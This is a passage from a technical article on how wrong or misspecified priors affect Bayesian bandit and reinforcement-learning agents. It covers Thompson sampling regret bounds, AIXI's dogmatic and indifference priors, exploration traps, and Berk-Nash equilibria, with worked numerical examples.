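With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the bound on lost reward is 2 out of a possible 10 at $H = 10$. It becomes useless at 50 steps, where it equals the maximum possible reward, and at $H = 100$ it is 200 out of a possible 100. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 10% over 1,000 steps, the priors would have to be within 0.00005 of each other.

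No proof can remove the square for all priors, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow this way. One arm among a great many gives a reward of nearly 1, and the others give almost nothing. An extra arm has probability $\epsilon$ of giving exactly 1, which would make it the best. Otherwise it gives very little, but the exact amount identifies the good arm among the others. With the right prior, a Thompson sampler pulls the extra arm with probability about $\epsilon$ at each step, because it might be the best. Once that pull has identified the good arm, the sampler gets nearly 1 on every remaining step. With a prior that sets $\epsilon$ to zero, it never pulls the extra arm and has to keep searching among the others.

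The loss over the remaining steps adds up to about $\epsilon H^2/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. For $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is half a payout. Almost all of it occurs in environments that have nearly the same probability under both priors. The construction is contrived, as its designers admit. It needs noise-free rewards, far more arms than steps, and an $\epsilon$ much smaller than $1/H$.

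A wrong prior can do much less harm in simpler problems. In another of their examples, one arm pays half the time and the other never pays, but the wrong prior gives a probability of 0.01 that the second arm always pays. Pulling the first arm teaches the agent nothing about the second, so the agent keeps this belief until it tries the second arm. It does that within 100 steps with probability 0.63, loses half a payout on average when it does, and never pulls that arm again. The expected loss is 0.32 payouts, whereas the general bound for this case, where $B$ is 0.5, is 100.

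### Which algorithms have this guarantee

The proof uses only one property of Thompson sampling, namely that a small change in the posterior makes a small change in the action probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm $n$-Monte Carlo if, after every history,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{action probabilities}) \le n \times \mathrm{TV}(\text{posteriors}),$$

where each distance is between the versions of the algorithm with the two priors. The bound on lost reward then becomes $2nH^2\epsilon B$. Any algorithm that bases each action on $n$ posterior samples qualifies, so $n$ is 1 for Thompson sampling.

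An algorithm that reacts to arbitrarily small probabilities does not qualify. Suppose an agent always pulls a certain arm if its prior gives any probability to that arm being the best. Raising this probability from zero to one in a billion changes the agent's action with certainty, so $n$ would have to be at least a billion. Smaller probabilities require a larger $n$, so no finite value is enough. If the arm is poor, the agent pulls it at every step even though its prior is almost perfect.

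The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A Bayes-optimal agent also fails it, because a tiny change in the prior can switch its choice when two arms are almost tied. Yet its loss has a better bound than Thompson sampling's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Moving the prior by $\epsilon$ changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most $\epsilon H$. Under $P'$, the agent's policy is at least as good as the policy that is optimal under $P$, so under $P$ it can be worse by at most $2\epsilon H$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible total reward of 100. The extra arm that hurts Thompson sampling does little harm to a Bayes-optimal agent, which would pull it at once for the information under either prior.

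A large $n$ therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is fragile. A tree-search planner that uses 10,000 fresh samples for each decision has $n = 10{,}000$, which makes the bound too large to be useful. But more samples bring the planner closer to the Bayes-optimal policy, which has a smaller bound. Some algorithms do lose more as $n$ grows. In the extra-arm problem, an algorithm that draws $n$ samples and pulls the arm with the highest value in any of them loses about $n$ times as much as Thompson sampling.

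Simchowitz and colleagues also extend the result to POMDPs with bounded rewards. They warn that if rewards are unbounded, an agent with the wrong prior may visit far worse states than it would have with the right prior, and the loss can be much larger.

### What a long horizon corrects

The bound can grow with the square of the horizon even though data usually correct a prior, because it is only an upper limit and its proof ignores any recovery by the agent. The proof assumes that the whole run is lost once two histories differ. Simchowitz and colleagues say that, over a very long horizon, a prior needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some small probability on the true environment.

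*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes how regret depends on the prior probability $p$ of the true environment when there are two arms and two candidate environments. Over $T$ steps, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. The upper bounds assume that no single observation can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. At $p = 0.001$, the factor $1/\sqrt{p}$ is about 32, far less than the factor of 1,000 that comes from dividing the Bayesian regret by $p$. For small $p$, the regret per step is of order $1/\sqrt{pT}$, so it becomes small only when the horizon $T$ is much longer than $1/p$.

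That can still be a long wait. In Liu and Li's worst case, one arm gives a reward half the time in both environments. The other gives a reward slightly more often than that in the true environment and slightly less often in the false one. An agent that believes in the false environment pulls the first arm, which teaches it nothing about which environment it is in. If $p$ is 0.001, it takes about 1,000 steps on average before it tries the second arm. An observer who saw the second arm's results from the start could overcome the prior with an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little. They find nearly the same worst-case dependence on the prior in EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that uses the prior as starting weights, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian methods.

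Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, separate the cost of learning from the cost of the wrong prior. For $K$ independent arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the average regret per step of Thompson sampling by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,D(P_1\,\|\,P_1')},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true prior for a single arm, $P_1$, to the agent's prior for it, $P_1'$. The first term shrinks as the agent learns, and the second has no such factor. Take two arms and $D = 0.0002$, which allows the priors for an arm to be up to 0.01 apart in total variation. Over 100 steps the terms are 0.083 and 0.014, or about 10 payouts in all, at a distance where the squared bound would already be useless. Over 10,000 steps the first term falls to 0.008 and the second is still 0.014.

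Cai and colleagues show that a lasting penalty is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a safe arm pays half the time, and a risky arm is equally likely to pay three quarters or one quarter of the time. The agent will act for $T$ steps, and its prior gives the higher rate a probability of only $1/T^2$. If $T$ is 1,000, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the risky arm at each step, and about a 0.1% chance of ever trying it. When the risky arm has the higher rate, an agent that never tries it loses an average of a quarter of a payout per step.

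The example doesn't contradict Liu and Li, because its prior gets worse as the horizon grows. If the probability stayed at one in a million, an agent that played for many millions of steps would try the risky arm and could learn its rate. Only a probability of zero would keep it from ever trying the arm.

The usual worst-case guarantees for Thompson sampling contain no lasting penalty for a wrong prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) attributes this to their assumption of diffuse priors, which ensure that the agent explores every arm enough. The extra regret from a diffuse prior can be modest. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies arms whose mean rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features, with unknown weights drawn from a Gaussian prior. Its regret bound has a one-off exploration term that increases with the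 prior's width and a second term that grows as $d\sqrt T$ times the noise level, whatever the prior's width. Suppose there are five features, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and the noise level is 1. Ignoring constants, doubling the standard deviation of each weight from 10 to 20 raises the one-off term from about 110 to 220, while the second term stays at about 500 over 10,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the weights come from the wide prior, so it doesn't directly give the extra regret from using a wide prior when a narrow one would be right.

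### Simulations with the wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues tested a bandit with 20 arms, 10 pulls and 16 possible tasks, each with a different best arm. Four tasks had a combined probability of 90%, but the wrong prior treated all 16 as equally likely. With the right prior, Thompson sampling usually chose its first pull from the best arms for those four tasks. With the wrong prior, it chose evenly among all 16 best arms. It never pulled the other four arms, which would have identified the task, because they never pay much. An algorithm that looks one step ahead did pull them, and with the right prior it earned far more than Thompson sampling did with any prior. We can learn little from this test about how tight the bound is, because the priors are 0.65 apart, and at that distance the bound is 13 times the largest possible loss.

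In MDPs, the best algorithm can also depend on the prior. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, compared several algorithms on the five-state Chain task, with 1,000 steps per run and 100,000 runs. BOLT plans as if it had already observed a fixed number of extra transitions to whichever state has the highest value. Their own algorithm, POT, adjusts that number to what is plausible under the posterior. BEB adds a bonus that shrinks as the pseudo-counts grow, and VBRB adds one based on the posterior variance.

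The agents first had a uniform prior with very little weight, a pseudo-count of 0.02 for each transition. With each algorithm tuned to its best setting, POT scored 347.5, BOLT 345.7, BEB 342.3 and VBRB 326.4. The uniform prior is false for Chain because each action leads to only two of the five states. Increasing its weight reversed the ranking, putting VBRB first and POT last.

Kawaguchi and Araya-López explain the reversal by greediness. POT explores least, which works well when the prior is harmless, while VBRB explores more than a good prior requires, so a bad prior affects it less. The formulas show how a heavy prior suppresses exploration. At its best setting of 1.4 extra transitions, BOLT treats an untried action as having a 95% chance of reaching the state it prefers. If each pseudo-count were 10 instead of 0.02, that chance would be 22%, barely above the prior's 20%. BEB's bonus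 for the same action would fall from about 2.3 to 0.05. The damage comes from the priors' weights, since even the heavy priors give some probability to transition probabilities arbitrarily close to the true ones, and enough data on each action would correct them. These results come from one small task, and its designers note that it does little to penalize over-exploration, which probably helped VBRB.

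A prior can also have the wrong form. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2021), in *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits*, tested this on bandits where each arm has its own state, which changes only when the agent pulls that arm. Rewards were 0 or 1, for which a Beta prior is right. The wrong prior was a Gaussian-Gamma distribution, which is meant for rewards that follow a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. The prior on transitions was correct in both cases. They drew 16 random problems with three arms of four states each, and ran each algorithm five times on each problem with each prior. Each run lasted 3,000 episodes, which averaged 100 steps.

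The error is fairly mild because an agent needs only the mean reward to plan, and the Gaussian model estimates that well. After seven successes in ten pulls, its estimate is 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.67 and 0.13 for a flat Beta prior. If anything, the agent is too uncertain, so it explores more.

Gast and colleagues found that performance was better with the right prior, but a version of posterior sampling that learns about each arm separately was fairly robust to the wrong one. Ordinary PSRL, which treats the three arms as a single MDP with 64 states, was more sensitive. Some runs strayed far from the average even with the right prior, and the wrong prior made this worse.

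## Can a prior stop the agent from ever learning?

Data can correct a wrongly weighted prior only if the agent collects them. An agent that always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, as in the earlier Beta(1,3) example, may never try the better one. Planning ahead doesn't always prevent this. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward 60% of the time, and a second arm, for which the agent has the same Beta(1,3) prior, gives a reward 90% of the time. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will never try the second arm, even though it accounts for the value of information.

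A deliberately generous estimate shows why. It assumes that a single pull would reveal the second arm's true rate. Under Beta(1,3), that rate is above 0.6 with probability 0.064, and when it is, the average excess is 0.1. The information would therefore be worth 0.0064 per step. All future steps together have a weight of 9, so the total is about 0.058. The pull gives up 0.35 on average, the difference between 0.6 and the prior mean of 0.25. A real pull reveals much less than the true rate, so the agent stays with the known arm and loses an average of 0.3 payouts per step for ever. The same calculation rules out the pull for every discount factor up to 0.98.

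Once the agent chooses the known arm, it will keep choosing it. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that any rule that depends only on the agent's belief repeats its choice while the belief stays the same, and pulling the known arm doesn't change that belief.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) studied a seller who can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how customers will respond. It showed that a seller who maximises expected discounted profit may settle permanently on the wrong price. This can happen even when the prior is not pessimistic, because an unlucky run of sales can produce a pessimistic posterior. Brezzi and Lai later generalised the result, but *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that their generalisation holds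 only for discounted rewards. Kelly proved in 1981 that the Gittins rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting.

Agents that don't plan ahead get stuck more easily. Suppose an agent pulls two arms once each, one with a 90% chance of success and one with a 60% chance, then always pulls whichever has the higher observed average. With probability 0.06, the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds, and the agent never returns to the better arm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes that such failures typically have positive probability in bandits with a finite number of arms. The main exceptions are problems in which the agent sees a new set of features before each choice and rewards are linear in those features. Even a correct prior doesn't protect a short-sighted agent. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) considers Bayesian agents who take turns,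 each pulling the arm that looks best given all earlier results. The arms' mean rewards are drawn from the agents' own prior, yet the Bayesian regret still grows in proportion to time.

### A prior over every computable world

A more open-minded prior might seem to be the cure. The broadest in common use belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter (2003) presented in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has prior weight

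$$2^{-\ell(q)},$$

so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Program length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can simulate any other. AIXI follows the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior. No real computer can run it, because the exact calculation is impossible even in principle, but it shows what a Bayesian agent could do if computing power were no obstacle. In any world that a program can simulate, AIXI is well-specified.

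The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where they work very well. If a program of $K$ bits computes the true probabilities of a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected sum of squared errors in Solomonoff's predictions over the whole infinite sequence is at most about $0.35K$ plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 350 plus the constant. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most the length of a compiler that translates between the machines, a type of result called an invariance theorem. A bad choice of machine therefore adds only a limited amount of extra error, and the predictions eventually become as good as before. Hutter hoped for a similar result for action and wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal."

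### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this hope fails for some reference machines. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, they build a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$. In their setup, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is the discounted average of its future rewards, so values also lie between 0 and 1.

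The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior, whose average prediction is $\xi$. Leike and Hutter then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where every reward is 0 for ever. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

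Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights don't add up to 1, but Bayes' rule rescales them. Every computable environment still has positive weight, because $\xi$ includes them all.

Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen the history $h$. Both components gave this history the same probability, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

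With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this stays at 0.909 from the start through a million steps. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they assign it different probabilities, and $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it obeys.

If the agent obeys, both components predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$. If it disobeys, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, we have

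$$\text{value of obeying} \;\ge\; V^\pi_\xi(h) \;>\; \varepsilon \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \text{value of disobeying},$$

and obedience is the only optimal choice. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, disobeying is worth at most 0.091.

Suppose $\pi$ has the delivery robot shuttle between the hallway and the office, which gives a reward of 0.12 per step, when going to the mailroom would give 0.8. One mailroom visit with any reward would refute $\nu$ completely, and odds of 10 to 1 are not much to overcome, but the robot never goes there. It would consider leaving its route only if it expected the route to give less than 0.1 per step.

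The agent obeys whenever the weight on hell is greater than one minus the value of obeying, so the weight doesn't have to be extreme. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. A weight of just over two thirds on hell is enough to keep the agent on this policy, where it does worse than random guessing. The threat fails if the agent maximizes only the next reward. Once such an agent has learned when $\pi$ is about to be wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying at that step, so the threat of hell doesn't stop it from choosing the other bit.

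### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, leaves the agent with no preferences. It applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. At each step, it flips the agent's action if the corresponding key bit is 1, then passes the resulting action to an ordinary machine that runs the rest of the program.

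All keys have the same prior weight. With $m=3$ there are eight keys, and they turn any three actions the agent takes into each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected rewards. The agent can't work out the key from experience, because each step uses a new bit. Every policy is Bayes-optimal, and what the agent does depends on how its designer breaks ties. The construction stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

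Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a prior that paralyses AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs a program only if it has a formal proof that the program never overestimates its own value. Leike's prior comes from a reference machine that makes every program output an impossibly high estimate of its value if a certain search ever finds a contradiction in arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the programs behave normally. But the consistency of arithmetic can't be proved within arithmetic, so AIXI*tl* can't verify any program and has nothing to run.

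### Intelligence relative to a machine

These examples rule out an invariance theorem for AIXI. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with four extra bits of program. Those four bits add less than 2 to the bound on a predictor's total squared error, but the same change of machine can make an agent lose most of the available reward at every step.

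Measures of intelligence based on the universal prior have the same weakness. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by that prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine, but its score can be close to 0 with another machine. For example, a tester who knows AIXI's first action can choose a machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and any other leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it almost the highest possible score.

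Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. If two policies differ, there is some history after which they act differently. A program can reproduce this history and then forever give the first policy a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't dominate the first. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

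### Would a natural machine help?

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, which could be a reason not to choose them, but they know of no good definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other. He hoped that a random walk from machine to machine would settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to require short compilers to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the four-bit compiler shows that at least one of the two compiler requirements does little to exclude dogmatic priors.

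The objection has some force against the extreme cases, but a milder failure affects every universal prior. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value it achieves from the current point on eventually approaches what the best policy would achieve from that same point.

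Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an exploratory action that leads into a long corridor without rewards. The corridor gets longer with time, so entering it at step 100 loses 99% of the discounted future reward. Let $w$ be the prior weight of this environment. The environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below $w$ while the agent is in it, and the agent always expects a value of at least $w/2$ from its best plan. If the agent kept exploring forever, its expected value on entering the corridor would fall towards zero, contradicting this bound. So it eventually stops exploring. A second environment is identical up to that point but afterwards gives a large reward at the end of a short corridor. This environment is also computable and has positive prior weight, but the agent no longer explores, so it never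 finds the reward. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Giving more weight to future rewards helps the agent learn here, as it does in bandits. An agent's effective horizon is the number of steps that make up nearly all of the discounted future. If a Bayes-optimal agent considers only MDPs in which it can always get back to any state, its policy is asymptotically optimal when this horizon grows without limit. Leike explains that exploring such an MDP from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps always make up 99% of the discounted future, so exploration never becomes negligible, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these MDPs.

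### Predicting its own path

Under any universal prior, even a dogmatic one, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. Hutter knew that this was not enough to make its actions converge to the best ones, because the agent also needs accurate predictions for actions it doesn't take. Still, the result means that AIXI doesn't keep being surprised, and that it will notice if its chosen policy yields low reward.

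Even this depends on the agent being separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They then consider a simple environment in which the reward at each step is 1 if the agent has just chosen action 1, and 0 if it has chosen action 0.

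AIXI learns this rule, but some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from ever becoming permanently confident that the reward will match the action. An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether this works for environments with chance outcomes is an open question.

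AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it has no correct hypothesis about its own behaviour and is misspecified. An older variant, reflective AIXI, avoids this with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which enlarges the hypothesis class to include the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each including the agent and any other agents that are learning at the same time. If the true universe is in the hypothesis class, an agent's predictions of both observations and actions converge to the truth, even though the other agents keep changing. An agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory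 recommends defection.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what happens, but the theorem doesn't require them to be accurate about actions nobody takes. An agent with an unfounded fear of some untried action could presumably keep it.

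### Making the agent explore

The direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, follows the Bayes-optimal policy until it could expect to learn more than a set amount by exploring, then explores for a whole effective horizon. Its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every environment of the class, whatever the prior weights, as long as the horizon grows more slowly than time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves a stronger result for an agent called Inq, which explores at random, with a higher probability the more it expects to learn. If Inq's horizon is bounded, the shortfall itself, not just the average, tends to zero in all computable environments. According to Leike, no deterministic policy can achieve this, so the randomness is essential.

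Thompson sampling also works, without a separate exploration rule. The version in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) is like PSRL, except that the agent keeps each sampled environment for an effective horizon instead of an episode. The expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, even if the environment has hidden states or depends on the entire past.

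Leike explains the idea by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups.

- Some have optimal policies that also work well in the true environment, and drawing one of these does no harm.
- Some promise more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent follows their policies, the rewards disappoint it, and these environments lose posterior weight.
- Some promise too little. Following their policies may teach the agent nothing, but whenever it draws from the first group instead, the rewards are better than this third group predicts.

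The true environment is in the first group and keeps some posterior weight, so the agent continues to draw from that group and the other two eventually lose their influence. This argument works for deterministic environments, and the general proof uses a different one.

Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one in eleven of the environments the robot draws has no threat of hell. The robot eventually draws an environment in which the mailroom is worth visiting, goes there, receives a reward and stops believing in hell.

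These guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them. The exploration may also lose more reward than it gains. In an example of Leike's, one arm always gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 other arms always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and falls 1 short of the best possible total. A Thompson sampler tries the other arms until it finds the best one, and falls about 50 short. Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, it learns which arm is best, but this gains it only 0.01 per step.

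### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Exploration is dangerous when a single action can have permanent consequences. Hutter's example has two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads permanently to heaven and the second to hell, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't test either action safely, because each leads to hell in one of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time in both environments.

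Leike shows that Thompson sampling does have this guarantee in recoverable environments, where the lasting loss from past mistakes tends to zero. The guarantee also requires the agent's effective horizon to keep growing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that takes a wrong turn and needs 20 steps without reward to get back loses 88% of its discounted future reward. As the horizon grows, the fraction lost over the same 20 steps approaches zero. A longer horizon doesn't help if the robot falls down the stairs and breaks, because it can't recover.

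Asymptotic optimality doesn't count such an accident as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, and once the robot has broken, every policy is equally bad. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent even has to enter every trap it hasn't ruled out, because there might be something valuable inside. Leike concludes, in a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

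*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything again and again, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes too powerless to do so. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state in which near-maximal rewards are certain forever, since it could then safely stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

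A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the danger before it acts, but its estimate of the danger comes from the prior. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step and comes to an unmarked door that leads either to heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, or to hell, where it is 0, with no way back. It should go through only if its probability of heaven is above 0.6. If its prior says 0.5, it stays outside for good and never learns whether it has avoided hell or is giving up 0.4 per step.

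## What happens when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

A misspecified agent can't learn the truth however much it explores, but it keeps updating its beliefs. In the simplest case, it only observes, so its actions don't affect the data. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth (Ghosh, 2025, *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*). The prior weights don't affect which hypotheses these are.

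### The closest hypothesis can recommend a bad bet

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, 20% and 80%. The divergence of the truth from the 80% hypothesis is 0.10, and from the 20% hypothesis it is 0.38. Each toss therefore moves the log-odds an average of 0.28 towards 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 80% have grown by a factor of about a trillion.

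Before each toss, someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above two thirds. The agent is now sure that this probability is 80%, so it values the bet at 0.4, accepts it every time and loses 0.2 per toss on average. More data only make it surer of the 80% hypothesis. If it had believed the 20% hypothesis, which is further from the truth, it would have declined. The 80% hypothesis has the lower divergence because it predicts the tosses better, but it puts the probability on the wrong side of two thirds, and the decision to bet depends only on that.

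Misspecification can also be harmless. In one of Ghosh's examples, each value of a process depends on the previous value and a random shock. The agent wrongly assumes that the shocks are normally distributed, but it still correctly learns how strongly each value depends on the previous one.

If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth and the posterior never settles. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) analyse this case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Each head multiplies the odds by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the agent is almost certain of one hypothesis, although the other is just as good. By then, the odds have returned to their starting value about 80 times on average.

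### When actions determine the data

An agent that acts influences which hypothesis is closest, because its policy determines which situations it sees. Its beliefs determine its policy, so the two have to be worked out together. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, did this for repeated one-step decisions and games. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to MDPs. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The misfit of hypothesis $\theta$ is

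$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\;D\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $T$ gives the true transition probabilities and $T_\theta$ gives those under $\theta$. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a policy and a set of frequencies $m$ for which some belief satisfies three conditions:

- the policy is optimal for an agent that holds this belief and never changes it;
- the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit $K(m,\theta)$;
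- following the policy in the true environment produces the frequencies $m$.

If the agent never takes an action, the weight $m(s,a)$ for that action is zero, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about what the action does and still fit perfectly.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the hypotheses vary continuously over a closed and bounded set, and every hypothesis that rules out something possible has others arbitrarily close to it that don't. With infinitely many states, an equilibrium may not exist. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example in which the state has no stable long-run distribution, so the last of the three equilibrium conditions can't hold.

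### The monopolist who overlooks runs of sales

In Esponda and Pouzo's main example, a monopolist sets a price in each period and either sells one unit or doesn't. A sale makes another sale more likely in the next period, perhaps because customers talk. The monopolist believes that only the price matters. Suppose she can charge 2 or 3, with no costs, and that the true chances of a sale are these:

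| | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After a period without a sale | 40% | 20% |
| After a period with a sale | 80% | 70% |

If she always charges 3, she sells in 40% of periods and earns 1.20 per period. Occasionally she tests the lower price of 2. Since 60% of these tests follow a period without a sale, she sells in 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%, or 56%, of them. Charging 2 therefore seems to earn only 1.12 per period, so she stays at 3.

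In fact, always charging 2 would earn 1.33 per period. She would sell in two thirds of periods, and each sale would make the next one more likely. She can't learn this from her tests, because she tries the lower price after the higher price has reduced demand. The best policy is to charge 2 after a period without a sale and 3 after a sale, which earns 1.54 per period. She can't consider this policy, because her hypotheses all assume that the last period doesn't affect the current one.

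She wouldn't stay at 2 if she started there, either. Two thirds of her tests of the higher price would then follow a sale, so she would sell in 53% of them. That would suggest earnings of 1.60, and she would switch. As she charged 3 more often, her rate of sales at that price would fall to 40%, but 3 would still look better than 2. If she had been convinced from the start that nobody would pay 3, and so had never tested it, she would have gone on earning 1.33. Exploration therefore lowers her income by about a tenth. Staying at 2 with that belief is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium, though Esponda and Pouzo set it aside because it doesn't survive experiments.

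Her data provide plenty of evidence against her model. At a price of 3, a sale follows 70% of sales but only 20% of failures, while her best hypothesis gives 40% in both cases. The misfit is 0.13 per period. If she had given the correct chances of a sale a prior probability of one in a million, about 110 periods of data would have brought them to even odds with her best hypothesis. Because she gave them zero, their probability stays at zero, and her posterior captures the overall sale rate of 40% but not the runs of sales and failures.

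Esponda and Pouzo show that for other sale probabilities the same error makes her charge less than she should, because she doesn't see that the high price works well just after a sale.

### The job seeker and the saver

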